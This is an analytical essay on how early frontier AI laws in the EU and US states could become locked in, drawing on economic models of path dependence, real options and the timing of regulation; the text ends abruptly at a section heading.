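# Path dependence and lock-in from early frontier AI governance choices

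## The first frontier AI laws and the two lock-in risks

Path dependence means that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Lock-in occurs when a rule stays in force because changing it is too hard, even though a better one is available. Both ideas are relevant to the first laws for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which governments in Europe and the United States wrote between 2023 and 2026, while researchers were still working out how to measure the dangers of such systems. Some of these laws may turn out to be too weak, and others may require the wrong things. How hard it will be to fix them depends on what each law contains and who has the power to amend it.

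People who advised on these laws saw early that governance choices can be hard to reverse, but they disagree about which mistake is more likely to become entrenched. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, warned that early governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies" and concluded that policymakers should build safety in from the start. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly observes that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", but recommends avoiding overregulation for now and spending heavily on expertise and institutions so that governments can regulate competently later.

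### What the laws regulate

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data that users can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time. Bommasani and colleagues listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models overtook both within months. Legislators need a test that companies can apply to themselves, which is hard to write for a category that changes so fast. Most statutes therefore use a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

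The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Congress has not passed, covers foundation models that use more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later modifications. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model or has started to. The bill adds two higher tiers, based on revenue and AI spending, each with heavier duties.

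Legislators mostly fear catastrophic harm from these models. The FRONTIER Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping somebody make or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The definition doesn't cover everyday complaints about AI, such as biased decisions or lost jobs.

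To find out whether a model could do any of this, developers and outside researchers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The tester picks a threat, writes tasks that stand in for the steps towards it, runs the model on those tasks and compares the score with a threshold. The developer then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. Every part of this process is open to dispute. The tasks may be easier or harder than the steps they represent, and a tester who prompts the model poorly may miss what it can do. Bommasani and colleagues wrote of "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and gave this as a reason to draw on history and simulation as well as test results.

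### Three regulatory stages

Laws on frontier AI can be at one of three stages, which differ in whom the public has to trust. At the disclosure stage, the developer publishes its safety practices or reports them to the state, and the law does not set the level of safety. At the outside verification stage, auditors whom the developer does not control check its claims. At the proof of safety stage, the developer may not go ahead until it has satisfied a regulator. Medicines are regulated this way, and Winter and Bullock, who oppose such a regime for AI at present, call it "FDA-style licensing" after the US Food and Drug Administration.

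An outside auditor may check whether a company did what its published safety framework promised, or whether the framework itself is adequate. A developer with a thin framework could easily pass a compliance audit but fail an adequacy audit. The FRONTIER Act includes both. Large developers would have to pay for a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge at least every six months whether their safeguards keep catastrophic risk below the model's expected benefits. Illinois enacted a compliance audit requirement in 2026.

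The FRONTIER Act would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development or use of a model on finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing adequate evidence. This power differs from proof of safety because the developer may proceed until the government makes its case, rather than having to make its own case first. None of the measures in the table below reaches the proof-of-safety stage.

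### The early choices as of December 2026

The European Union's 2024 AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for foundation models. A Code of Practice gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. In the United States, the first federal step was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded. The states then took the lead.

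In 2024, California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which would have set up a regulatory framework meant to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened the expert group that wrote the California report. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which carries out much of what the group recommended. The Governor of California's office titled its announcement *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and a "very light-touch approach".

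New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that California, New York and Illinois share one "core regulatory template". Illinois legislators added the yearly audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois requirement in New York or California, and the law firm is more likely to have read the statutes closely.

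| Measure | Date | Stage | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Code published July 2025; duties in application since 2 August 2025 | Disclosure, with internal risk management | Developers document their models; those with the most capable models also assess and reduce risks |
| California SB 53 | Signature 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure | Public safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports |
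| New York RAISE Act, with amendments (S.8828) | Signature December 2025; in force from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure | Close to California's template |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure, then outside verification | The same template, plus yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills of 2025 | Outside verification (proposals) | SB 813: private verification bodies with state approval; AB 1405: a state register of AI auditors |
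| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | None (voluntary) | Company commitments without legal force |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduction 23 July 2026; pending | Disclosure and outside verification (proposals) | Public frameworks, yearly audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders |

The last row describes the July text of the bill, which Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is already rewriting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

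### Too little, or the wrong thing

A disclosure law can make further regulation harder to pass, because legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with the matter, and companies that have organised their reporting around the law will resist additions. The audit duty in Illinois met this kind of resistance during the debate from TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, PYMNTS reported. The duty became law, but seventeen days after the governor signed it, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three fields. One of these is third-party auditing, which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines broadly enough to include any state rule that makes a developer obtain approval before it trains or releases a model.

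If Congress had passed that text, developers would still have faced federal audits, so the bill is only partly a case of disclosure crowding out verification. But it would have kept every state from moving on to requiring proof of safety. It is unclear from the wording whether the Illinois audits, which begin only in 2028, would have counted as "new". Trahan has since backed away from the clause. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an outline of 19 November under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

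SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, is a smaller but more precise example of treating one regime as sufficient. If a developer already has a comparable safety protocol and accepts the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice, the bill would count it as complying with one of its own requirements. This would reduce paperwork, but if Illinois legislators later wanted to require more than the European code does, they would first have to take the exemption away from companies that had come to rely on it.

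An early mandate carries the opposite danger. It makes passing a named test, staying under a limit or obtaining approval a legal duty before the methods are mature, and the method it names may soon be useless. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that limited copying. People went on to copy music on personal computers, which the Act did not cover, and Winter and Bullock judge that the arrival of these computers made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

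A law that named a particular AI evaluation would probably become outdated even faster. Developers release new models every few months, and once every new model reaches the top score, the test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Companies would still pay to be certified under it for as long as the law remained in force. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act evidently expect this, since their bill names no test. Each verification organization would instead propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Department of Commerce would have to revoke an organization's licence if advances in technology made those methods obsolete.

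So far there is a counterexample to each lock-in risk. Less than a year after California enacted its disclosure law, Illinois legislators used it as a template and added audits. That is some evidence that light laws can serve as a base for stricter ones, though a different legislature took the step and nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Illinois law. Colorado's experience suggests that stricter mandates can also be reversed. Its AI Act of 2024 put a duty of care on companies that build or use automated decision systems, a broader target than frontier models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the state replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a law that rests on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information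 Center, an advocacy group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

### Why the remedies conflict

The obvious protection against either lock-in risk makes the other one worse. A legislature that doubts today's evaluations has good reason to require only disclosure, because then it cannot write a bad test into law. But that choice is safe only if the legislature can count on moving to stricter rules once danger becomes plain, and the probability of this is the chance of tightening. If the chance of tightening is low, there is a case for a mandate now, while one is politically possible, even with a poor test. That in turn is safe only if legislators or regulators can withdraw or correct the mandate when it proves wrong, and the probability of this is the chance of revising. Two legislators who agree on how dangerous AI is could reasonably vote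 for opposite bills because they estimate these two probabilities differently.

Failed bills also change the odds for later ones. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the campaign for SB 1047 left California with an organised opposition that would reassemble quickly at the next attempt, and that warning about harms which had not arrived would damage safety advocates' credibility. He thought they should have built expert institutions first and pushed for binding rules later. He granted that this argument is weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly, with no moderate accidents to serve as warnings. Two years later, the record partly supports him. Three states have passed frontier laws, which is more than he seemed to expect, but all three are mainly disclosure laws.

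The important question about each entry in the table is who can change it, how quickly, and in which direction. A new president revoked the 2023 executive order. The White House Accord is not binding, so a company can presumably withdraw from it. The FRONTIER Act's clauses differ in how they could be changed. Commerce would have to review its rules for safety frameworks every year and could tighten or loosen them. It could raise the training-compute threshold by regulation, which would release developers from the law, but only Congress could lower it. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency power. No other statute would authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the section that creates this power.

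## Why rules become harder to change over time

Some choices become more attractive each time someone makes them. Economists call this increasing returns, and it is the usual explanation for path dependence. They have mostly assumed the opposite, that markets correct themselves. When the price of oil rises sharply, for example, people use less and drill for more, and the price falls again. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed that under increasing returns people can get stuck with a technology that is not the best one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily move them off it. His argument was about technologies, but legislatures also copy one another, and political scientists have since applied the same reasoning to laws.

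### Arthur's adoption table

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis dispute what one of Arthur's examples proves. In the example, people choose between technologies A and B one after another, and each person's payoff depends on how many others have already chosen the same technology. The first person would get 10 from A or 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten adopters. B's payoff rises faster and equals A's at thirty adopters, so it gains about 3 for every ten if the increase is steady.

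| Earlier adopters of the same option | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first person chooses A because its payoff is 10 and B's is 4. A's payoff rises as more people choose it, so everyone who follows also chooses A, and B never improves because no one adopts it. At the start, a government could tip the choice to B by adding a little more than 6 to its payoff. After thirty people have chosen A, it would have to add more than 9, and after a hundred, more than 16, because A's payoff has risen to 20 while B's is still 4.

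The number of adopters beyond which B would have been the better choice for the group depends on whether early adopters share in later improvements. If they do, as telephone users do when more people get telephones, B is better beyond thirty adopters. If each person keeps the payoff they got on the day they chose, B's later gains must first make up for its lower early payoffs. Liebowitz and Margolis put the break-even point in that case at fifty, but adding up the payoffs ten people at a time gives seventy, when each option's payoffs total 910.

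Now suppose the adopters are state legislatures choosing between two model laws. Text A is a disclosure law that a state can copy from a neighbour in one session. Text B requires outside auditors to verify safety. The first state to adopt B would gain little because it would have no trained auditors or agreed methods, while the thirtieth would find an established profession. If each legislature considers only what the two texts offer today, all of them copy A. Whether B would be worth having also depends on whether early adopters share in later improvements. With illustrative break-even points of thirty adoptions if they do and seventy if they don't, B would be worth having across the fifty states only in the first case. Thirty is probably the better guide, since an early state could hire the same auditors as a late one once those auditors had gained experience.

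The comparison is imperfect because Arthur's technologies exclude each other and his adopters choose only once. Legislatures can amend their laws and combine texts, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's disclosure template. The disclosure requirements may have made the audits easier to write, because auditors need published promises to check a company's conduct against. Arthur's table fits better where a legislature must choose, for instance between two definitions of a frontier developer.

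Chance plays no part in this table, since A wins whoever goes first. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes a case where chance matters. Two equally common types of people arrive in random order, one naturally preferring A and the other B. Someone who prefers A gets *a* + *r* × (number of A adopters) from A, and *b* + *r* × (number of B adopters) from B, where *a* is larger than *b* and *r* is the benefit each further adopter adds. This person chooses B instead once B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If the preference for A is worth 6 and each adopter adds 1, a lead of seven is enough. From then on both types choose B, and its lead can only grow. A few early arrivals of one type can therefore decide the outcome for everybody, and a different order of arrival could have produced the opposite result.

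### What makes a law self-reinforcing

Political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. He began with four conditions that economist Brian Arthur had identified as sources of path dependence in technology: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and expectations that come true because people act on them. All four have counterparts in regulation.

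Companies spend money on staff, templates and reporting lines to comply with a new law. Pierson argues that these investments keep yielding benefits, so they still matter to later decisions, even though economists normally advise people to ignore sunk costs (money already spent). The templates keep compliance cheap, while a different rule would require new spending. A company that fought a disclosure law may therefore end up defending it against an audit law. The effect probably protects a strict rule less well against repeal, because a company that has paid to meet the rule usually saves money if the legislature repeals it.

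Rules also create jobs and businesses for people who then have an interest in keeping them. Agencies hire staff to run the rules, and lawyers, auditors and consultants build businesses around them. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on 58 American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. She counted only groups that had become very large, so the figures are little evidence about small ones, but they suggest that organised interests tend to last once established. An audit mandate would create such interests faster than a disclosure law would. Auditors in Illinois will start earning fees in 2028, and the verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act would depend on their federal licences for business. Both groups would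 have a strong reason to oppose repeal, even if their tests turned out to be poor.

Legal precedent makes a law's existing wording more valuable. Courts in common-law countries generally follow earlier decisions, so each ruling on a phrase makes its meaning more predictable, and a legislature that redrafts the phrase loses some of that predictability. California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so courts have had little time to build up precedent on it.

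Shared definitions become locked in more quickly. A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois wants "frontier developer" and "safety incident" to mean the same thing in all three, and every state that copies the existing wording gives the next one a stronger reason to do so. But a central government can break this kind of lock-in fairly easily. In Pierson's example, Britain's change to the metric system, the cost of switching was fairly low, and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at the same time, which a government, unlike a market, can order. Congress could similarly replace a shared definition. Pierson doubts that governments will often manage this where switching costs are high.

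These pressures matter more when more people can block a change, though that number does not usually grow over time. A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. A fairly small group with an interest in the existing rule needs to win at only one of these points. Pierson adds that lawmakers sometimes deliberately make their own creations hard to alter because they expect their opponents to hold power later. Reform is also difficult because its costs usually come immediately, while its benefits often go to whoever holds office later. In 1981, President Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, reportedly declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010 when asked about the long-term finances of Social Security.

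Voters and politicians also find it hard to tell whether a policy works, so they correct mistakes slowly. Frontier AI laws meant to prevent catastrophes are especially hard to judge, because the absence of a catastrophe could be due to an effective law or to luck.

### Durable or locked in

Liebowitz and Margolis object that a choice can last for a long time without being a mistake. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life without harm. In other cases, people later discover that another path would have been better, but nobody could have known this when they chose. Liebowitz and Margolis count a lasting choice as a failure only if a better path was feasible and somebody knew, or could have found out, that it was better. They think these errors, which they call remediable, are rare because people who would gain from a better option have a reason to bring about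 the change.

Their main evidence is a case that others had cited as an example of lock-in. Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975, and the American company RCA began selling the rival VHS format only in the summer of 1977. Within months VHS was outselling Beta in the United States, and by mid-1979 it led by more than two to one. Sony's two-year head start did not lock buyers in, because they wanted tapes that could hold a whole film or football game, and the larger VHS cassettes had room for more tape. Expert reviews found no consistent advantage in picture quality for Beta.

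Pierson replied that this way out of lock-in barely exists in politics. Sony and its rivals owned their formats and could expect to profit from promoting them, but nobody can patent a statute or sell shares in one. A legislator who takes the political risk of replacing a bad law gets very little of the benefit. This seems right about legislators, but industry groups and advocacy organisations do spend money on drafting and promoting laws, so the mechanism still exists in politics, though weakly. Pierson accepted that remediability is a sensible standard for policy advice, even if historians also want to explain errors that nobody could have avoided.

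The dispute suggests three tests for whether a rule is really locked in.

For path dependence to explain a rule, the early choice must have been contingent, meaning that it could easily have gone another way. Otherwise the same interests would have produced the same rule at any date, and the timing explains nothing. Arthur's 1989 table doesn't meet this condition, because its adopters are trapped by looking only at today's payoff, not by any accident. California's choice of a light law may not meet it either. The choice followed from one governor's veto of SB 1047, but New York's legislature had already passed a similar light bill when Newsom signed SB 53, which suggests that the same pressures were at work in both states.

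A better alternative must have been available, one that someone can identify and that could be adopted in practice. An ideal rule that would have been better is not enough. Whether such an alternative exists for audits of frontier models will remain an open question at least until the first Illinois audits.

A rule is locked in only if switching costs are the reason it stays. One test is whether the legislature would pass the same rule today if it were starting from nothing. If it would, the rule has survived because people still want it. Liebowitz and Margolis would say that keeping a rule is sensible if changing it costs more than it brings, and they are right about society as a whole. A rule is locked in when change would bring more than it costs overall, but the people who could make the change would bear the costs while others would get the benefits.

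### The early internet as a test case

Bommasani and colleagues chose the internet as their main example of path dependence for California's policymakers. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community of users who trusted one another, and designed more for isolated computers than for a network. An early warning came in 1976, when an article in *ACM Computing Surveys* documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. Another came in 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program meant only to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day.

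Prosecutors convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. By 2002 the internet included commercial service providers, governments, copyright holders and millions of users, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws had by then "effectively become locked in". They draw on this history in advising that safety be built into AI from the start, and add that the opportunity to do so may not last.

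The internet is the best example of switching costs, at least in its later years, because changing a protocol after commercialisation required a great many independent parties to change together. Switching costs are a less convincing explanation for the years just after 1988, when the network was much smaller. Bommasani and colleagues themselves say that policymakers responded to individual incidents instead of making structural reforms, which sounds more like inattention.

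The evidence on the other two tests is thinner. The early design was only partly contingent, since a small network of trusted users gave its builders little reason to invest in security. It is also unclear whether they had a better alternative. Researchers had identified weaknesses, but those writing in 1976 also said that the complexity of existing operating systems made security very difficult to achieve. Bommasani and colleagues do not name a secure design that the builders could have adopted, and they acknowledge that the early choices enabled the internet's enormous benefits. They put the cost of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars a year and then put consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Neither figure is an estimate of what a more secure design would have saved. The case shows that a design becomes more expensive to change as people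 build on it, but it does not show that the original design was a remediable mistake.

The internet example concerns technology, whereas a legislature can amend a statute without asking millions of people to replace their equipment. Bommasani and colleagues note other differences. For example, AI systems can be tested in isolation, and their release can be controlled more closely. They are also more cautious about early rules than the internet example alone would suggest. They advise policymakers to create ways to revise the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers, and to replace the metric if necessary.

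Their example of cigarette warnings comes closer to lock-in by law. In 1966, two years after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer, the first federal rules required a single line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger warnings, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The weaker federal rules overrode stricter state efforts, so although a better alternative clearly existed, states could no longer adopt it without help from Congress. The early choice was probably not an accident, though, because an industry with that much influence would likely have got a weak label whenever Congress took up the question.

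## Deciding when to regulate: the Collingridge dilemma and the value of waiting

A technology is easiest for a society to steer while it is new, before companies and users have built much around it. But at that stage nobody can foresee most of the harm it will do, and by the time the harm is plain, changing the technology has become slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

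Collingridge wrote about control over technologies, but laws become hard to change in much the same way, because companies, auditors and courts build on them. A legislature that regulates AI early to avoid losing control of the technology can therefore end up with a rule that is hard to revise.

One answer to the dilemma is the precautionary principle, which in its strict form bars an activity until its proponents have proved it safe. Collingridge instead assumed that decision makers would often be wrong, so he advised them to choose options whose faults would show up quickly and be easy to correct. In practice this means moving in small steps, spreading decisions among several bodies, and avoiding technologies too large or inflexible to alter later.

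The advice favours neither disclosure laws nor mandates, because which is easier to correct depends on how likely each is to be tightened or revised. Trial and error also works only for errors that a society can recover from. Legislators wrote the frontier AI laws mainly with catastrophes in mind, and a society might not recover from even one error of that kind.

### Options and irreversible choices

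Economists reached a similar preference for flexibility by calculating its value. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. A real option is the same kind of right over a practical decision, such as whether to build a factory. A company that can wait to build until it knows how much it will sell has a valuable option, which it gives up when it starts building. It should therefore build now only if the factory's expected earnings cover the value of that option as well as the cost of construction.

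Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that waiting can have extra value when a choice cannot be undone. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam, and expects to learn later how much the valley is worth. If it waits, it can use that knowledge to decide whether to build, but if it floods the valley now, the knowledge will be useless. Comparing only the expected value of the dam with that of the valley leaves out this advantage of waiting, and so favours building too much. The result holds even if the government is indifferent to risk, provided that it will learn something and can act on it.

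It isn't obvious which choice in AI policy resembles the dam. Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that in environmental policy both regulation and harm can be irreversible. Power stations that are made to install filters cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution builds up and stays for centuries, waiting does permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. Both effects exist for AI. Companies cannot recover what they spend on compliance, and a legislature may be unable to repeal a mandate. But no regulator can recall a model once thieves have copied its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it.

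Thinking in terms of options does not always lead people to recommend waiting. Gibson and Tang, at the Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment with its own options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. On that view, even an early law can preserve flexibility, as long as policymakers are willing to reopen it. Gibson and Tang consider the potential harm from AI near-existential, so they advise policymakers to err on the side of caution.

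### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the chance of tightening (*a*) and the chance of revising (*r*) work together. There are two periods. The danger from AI is real with probability 0.2, and at the end of period 1 everyone learns whether it is. A mandate costs 10 in each period it is in force. If the danger is real and unchecked, the harm is 10 in period 1 and 100 in period 2.

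If the legislature waits, the expected harm in period 1 is 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the danger then proves real, the legislature passes a mandate with probability *a*. The mandate costs 10 and prevents all further harm. Without a mandate, the harm is 100. The expected cost of period 2 is therefore 0.2 × (10*a* + 100(1 − *a*)) = 20 − 18*a*, and the total expected cost of waiting is 22 − 18*a*.

Now suppose the legislature passes a mandate at once, with a test that averts a share *e* of the harm.

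- The mandate costs 10 in period 1, plus an expected 2 in period 2 for the case where the danger is real and the mandate stays, which makes 12.
- If the danger is not real, the legislature fails to repeal the mandate with probability 1 − *r* and pays another 10 for nothing. This adds 8(1 − *r*).
- The harm that the test lets through in period 1 adds 2(1 − *e*).
- In period 2 the legislature corrects a weak test with probability *r*, so the harm that still gets through adds 20(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*).

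| Chance of changing course (*a* if waiting, *r* if mandating) | Cost of waiting | Cost of a mandate with a perfect test (*e* = 1) | Cost of a mandate whose test averts half the harm (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 16 | 22 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 13 |

If the legislature had to decide once and for all, a perfect mandate would cost 20 and doing nothing would cost 22, so the mandate would be slightly better. If the legislature could be certain of tightening the rules later, waiting would cost only 4, which makes the option to wait worth 16. If it could never tighten them later, the option would be worth nothing.

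With a perfect test, waiting is better whenever *a* exceeds (1 + 4*r*)/9. If the legislature could certainly repeal an unneeded mandate, *a* would have to be above 0.56 for waiting to be better. If it could never repeal one, *a* would only have to be above 0.11. A mandate is therefore easier to justify when the legislature can repeal it later.

If the test is weak and averts only half the harm, waiting is better whenever *a* exceeds *r* − 0.5. If nobody could ever correct a mandate using this test, it would cost 31, and waiting would be better even with no chance of tightening. In the worst case, where the legislature can neither tighten nor revise, a test would have to avert more than 91 percent of the harm for a mandate to be better than no rule. Evaluators of frontier models cannot yet say what share of the harm their tests would avert.

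The case for waiting weakens quickly as danger becomes more likely. If the probability of danger is 0.5 instead of 0.2 and the test is perfect, waiting is better only if *a* exceeds (7 + *r*)/9, which is between 0.78 and 0.89. People who disagree about how likely the danger is may therefore disagree about when to regulate, even if they agree about legislatures.

A legislature that waits can also spend money on preparation, such as training inspectors. In the example, each unit of *a* is worth 18, so a preparatory measure that costs 1 is worthwhile if it raises *a* by more than 0.056. A measure that lowers *a* does harm even if it costs nothing.

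### How society learns about harm

Economists have built formal models of how fast society should adopt a technology like AI when it may prove harmful. They reach different recommendations largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether it is harmful.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns simply by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may strike at an unknown date, after which the new technology does more harm than good, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In their illustration, the probability that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent and, by their formula, falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster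 and 3 percent after forty.

The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year rather than the old one's 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when the technology grows faster because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters little when the eventual gains are large. In the published article, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this finding to cases where the damage is large.

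These figures are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that go into them, and no government could now keep AI out of most industries for decades. The more useful finding is that companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes that vary by sector could correct this. If governments cannot set them, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

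Waiting alone may reveal very little, however. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Use brings a benefit *b*, and if AI is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Without learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*.

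Learning raises that limit if the planner can withdraw AI after discovering harm. Full adoption now reveals whether AI is harmful, so the planner can keep it if it is safe and drop it if it is not. If the planner gives period 2 a weight of δ, adoption is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his own payoffs give a plus.) If, for illustration, the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and δ is 0.9, the limit rises from 0.25 to 0.39. A planner who thought harm 35 percent likely should therefore accept an expected loss now to find out whether AI is harmful.

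Gans also considers cases where nobody can withdraw AI and where laboratory testing can reveal harm without public use. The table shows how learning changes the best pace of early adoption in each case, compared with no learning.

| How the planner learns | AI can be withdrawn | AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Through public use | Faster | Slower if the planner expects AI to be beneficial on balance; possibly faster if not |
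| Through laboratory tests | No change | Slower if the planner expects AI to be beneficial on balance; no change if not |

Evaluations of frontier models are a form of laboratory testing, while incident reports under the state disclosure laws come from use. Gans notes that laboratory tests may miss harm that depends on how people change their behaviour, as with AI in schools or on social media. That argument is much weaker for help with biological weapons, because testers can look for it before release and discovering it through use would be dangerous.

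### Whether developers can judge the danger

A government could also let developers decide and make them pay for any harm they cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that this works only if developers and society agree about the risk. In their model, a single developer can sell an AI product to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group (beta testing). A larger trial is more likely to reveal whether the product is harmful, and the developer can withdraw the product afterward.

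A developer that is more optimistic than society expects to pay less for harm than society expects to suffer, so it releases too much. Bankruptcy adds to the problem because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its means. A tax based on expected harm could correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be worried. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the regulator does better by limiting the size of a trial release and then deciding from the results whether to allow full release. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator skips the trial.

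This amounts to an argument for regulatory approval, at least for risky products, but it rests on strong assumptions. In the model, the regulator's estimate of the risk is also society's, so the regulator cannot be too fearful. The trial must also produce usable information. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant companies may capture the regulator, that harm is hard to measure, and that testing would require large public investment.

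*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a different model and is more favourable to liability. In the model, two technologies compete and either may turn out to be harmful. Gans finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than banning a technology beforehand. One reason is that it can be worth doing more research on the leading technology until its benefits outweigh even a known harm, and a ban would prevent that research. But everyone in the model starts with the same estimate of the danger, and Guerreiro and colleagues agree that liability works under that condition. The choice between liability and approval therefore depends on whether frontier developers are more optimistic than everyone else, and on whether they could pay for a catastrophe.

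The adoption models of Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans, and Guerreiro and colleagues do not allow for rules that nobody can withdraw, although Acemoglu and Lensman's and Gans's models allow for technologies that nobody can withdraw. In all three, the planner or regulator relaxes a restriction as soon as the evidence allows, as if the chance of revising it, *r*, were 1. In the invented example with a perfect test, this assumption favors a mandate as much as possible. Lowering *r* from 1 to 0 reduces the minimum chance of tightening needed to justify waiting from 0.56 to 0.11.

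### Whether delay is cheap

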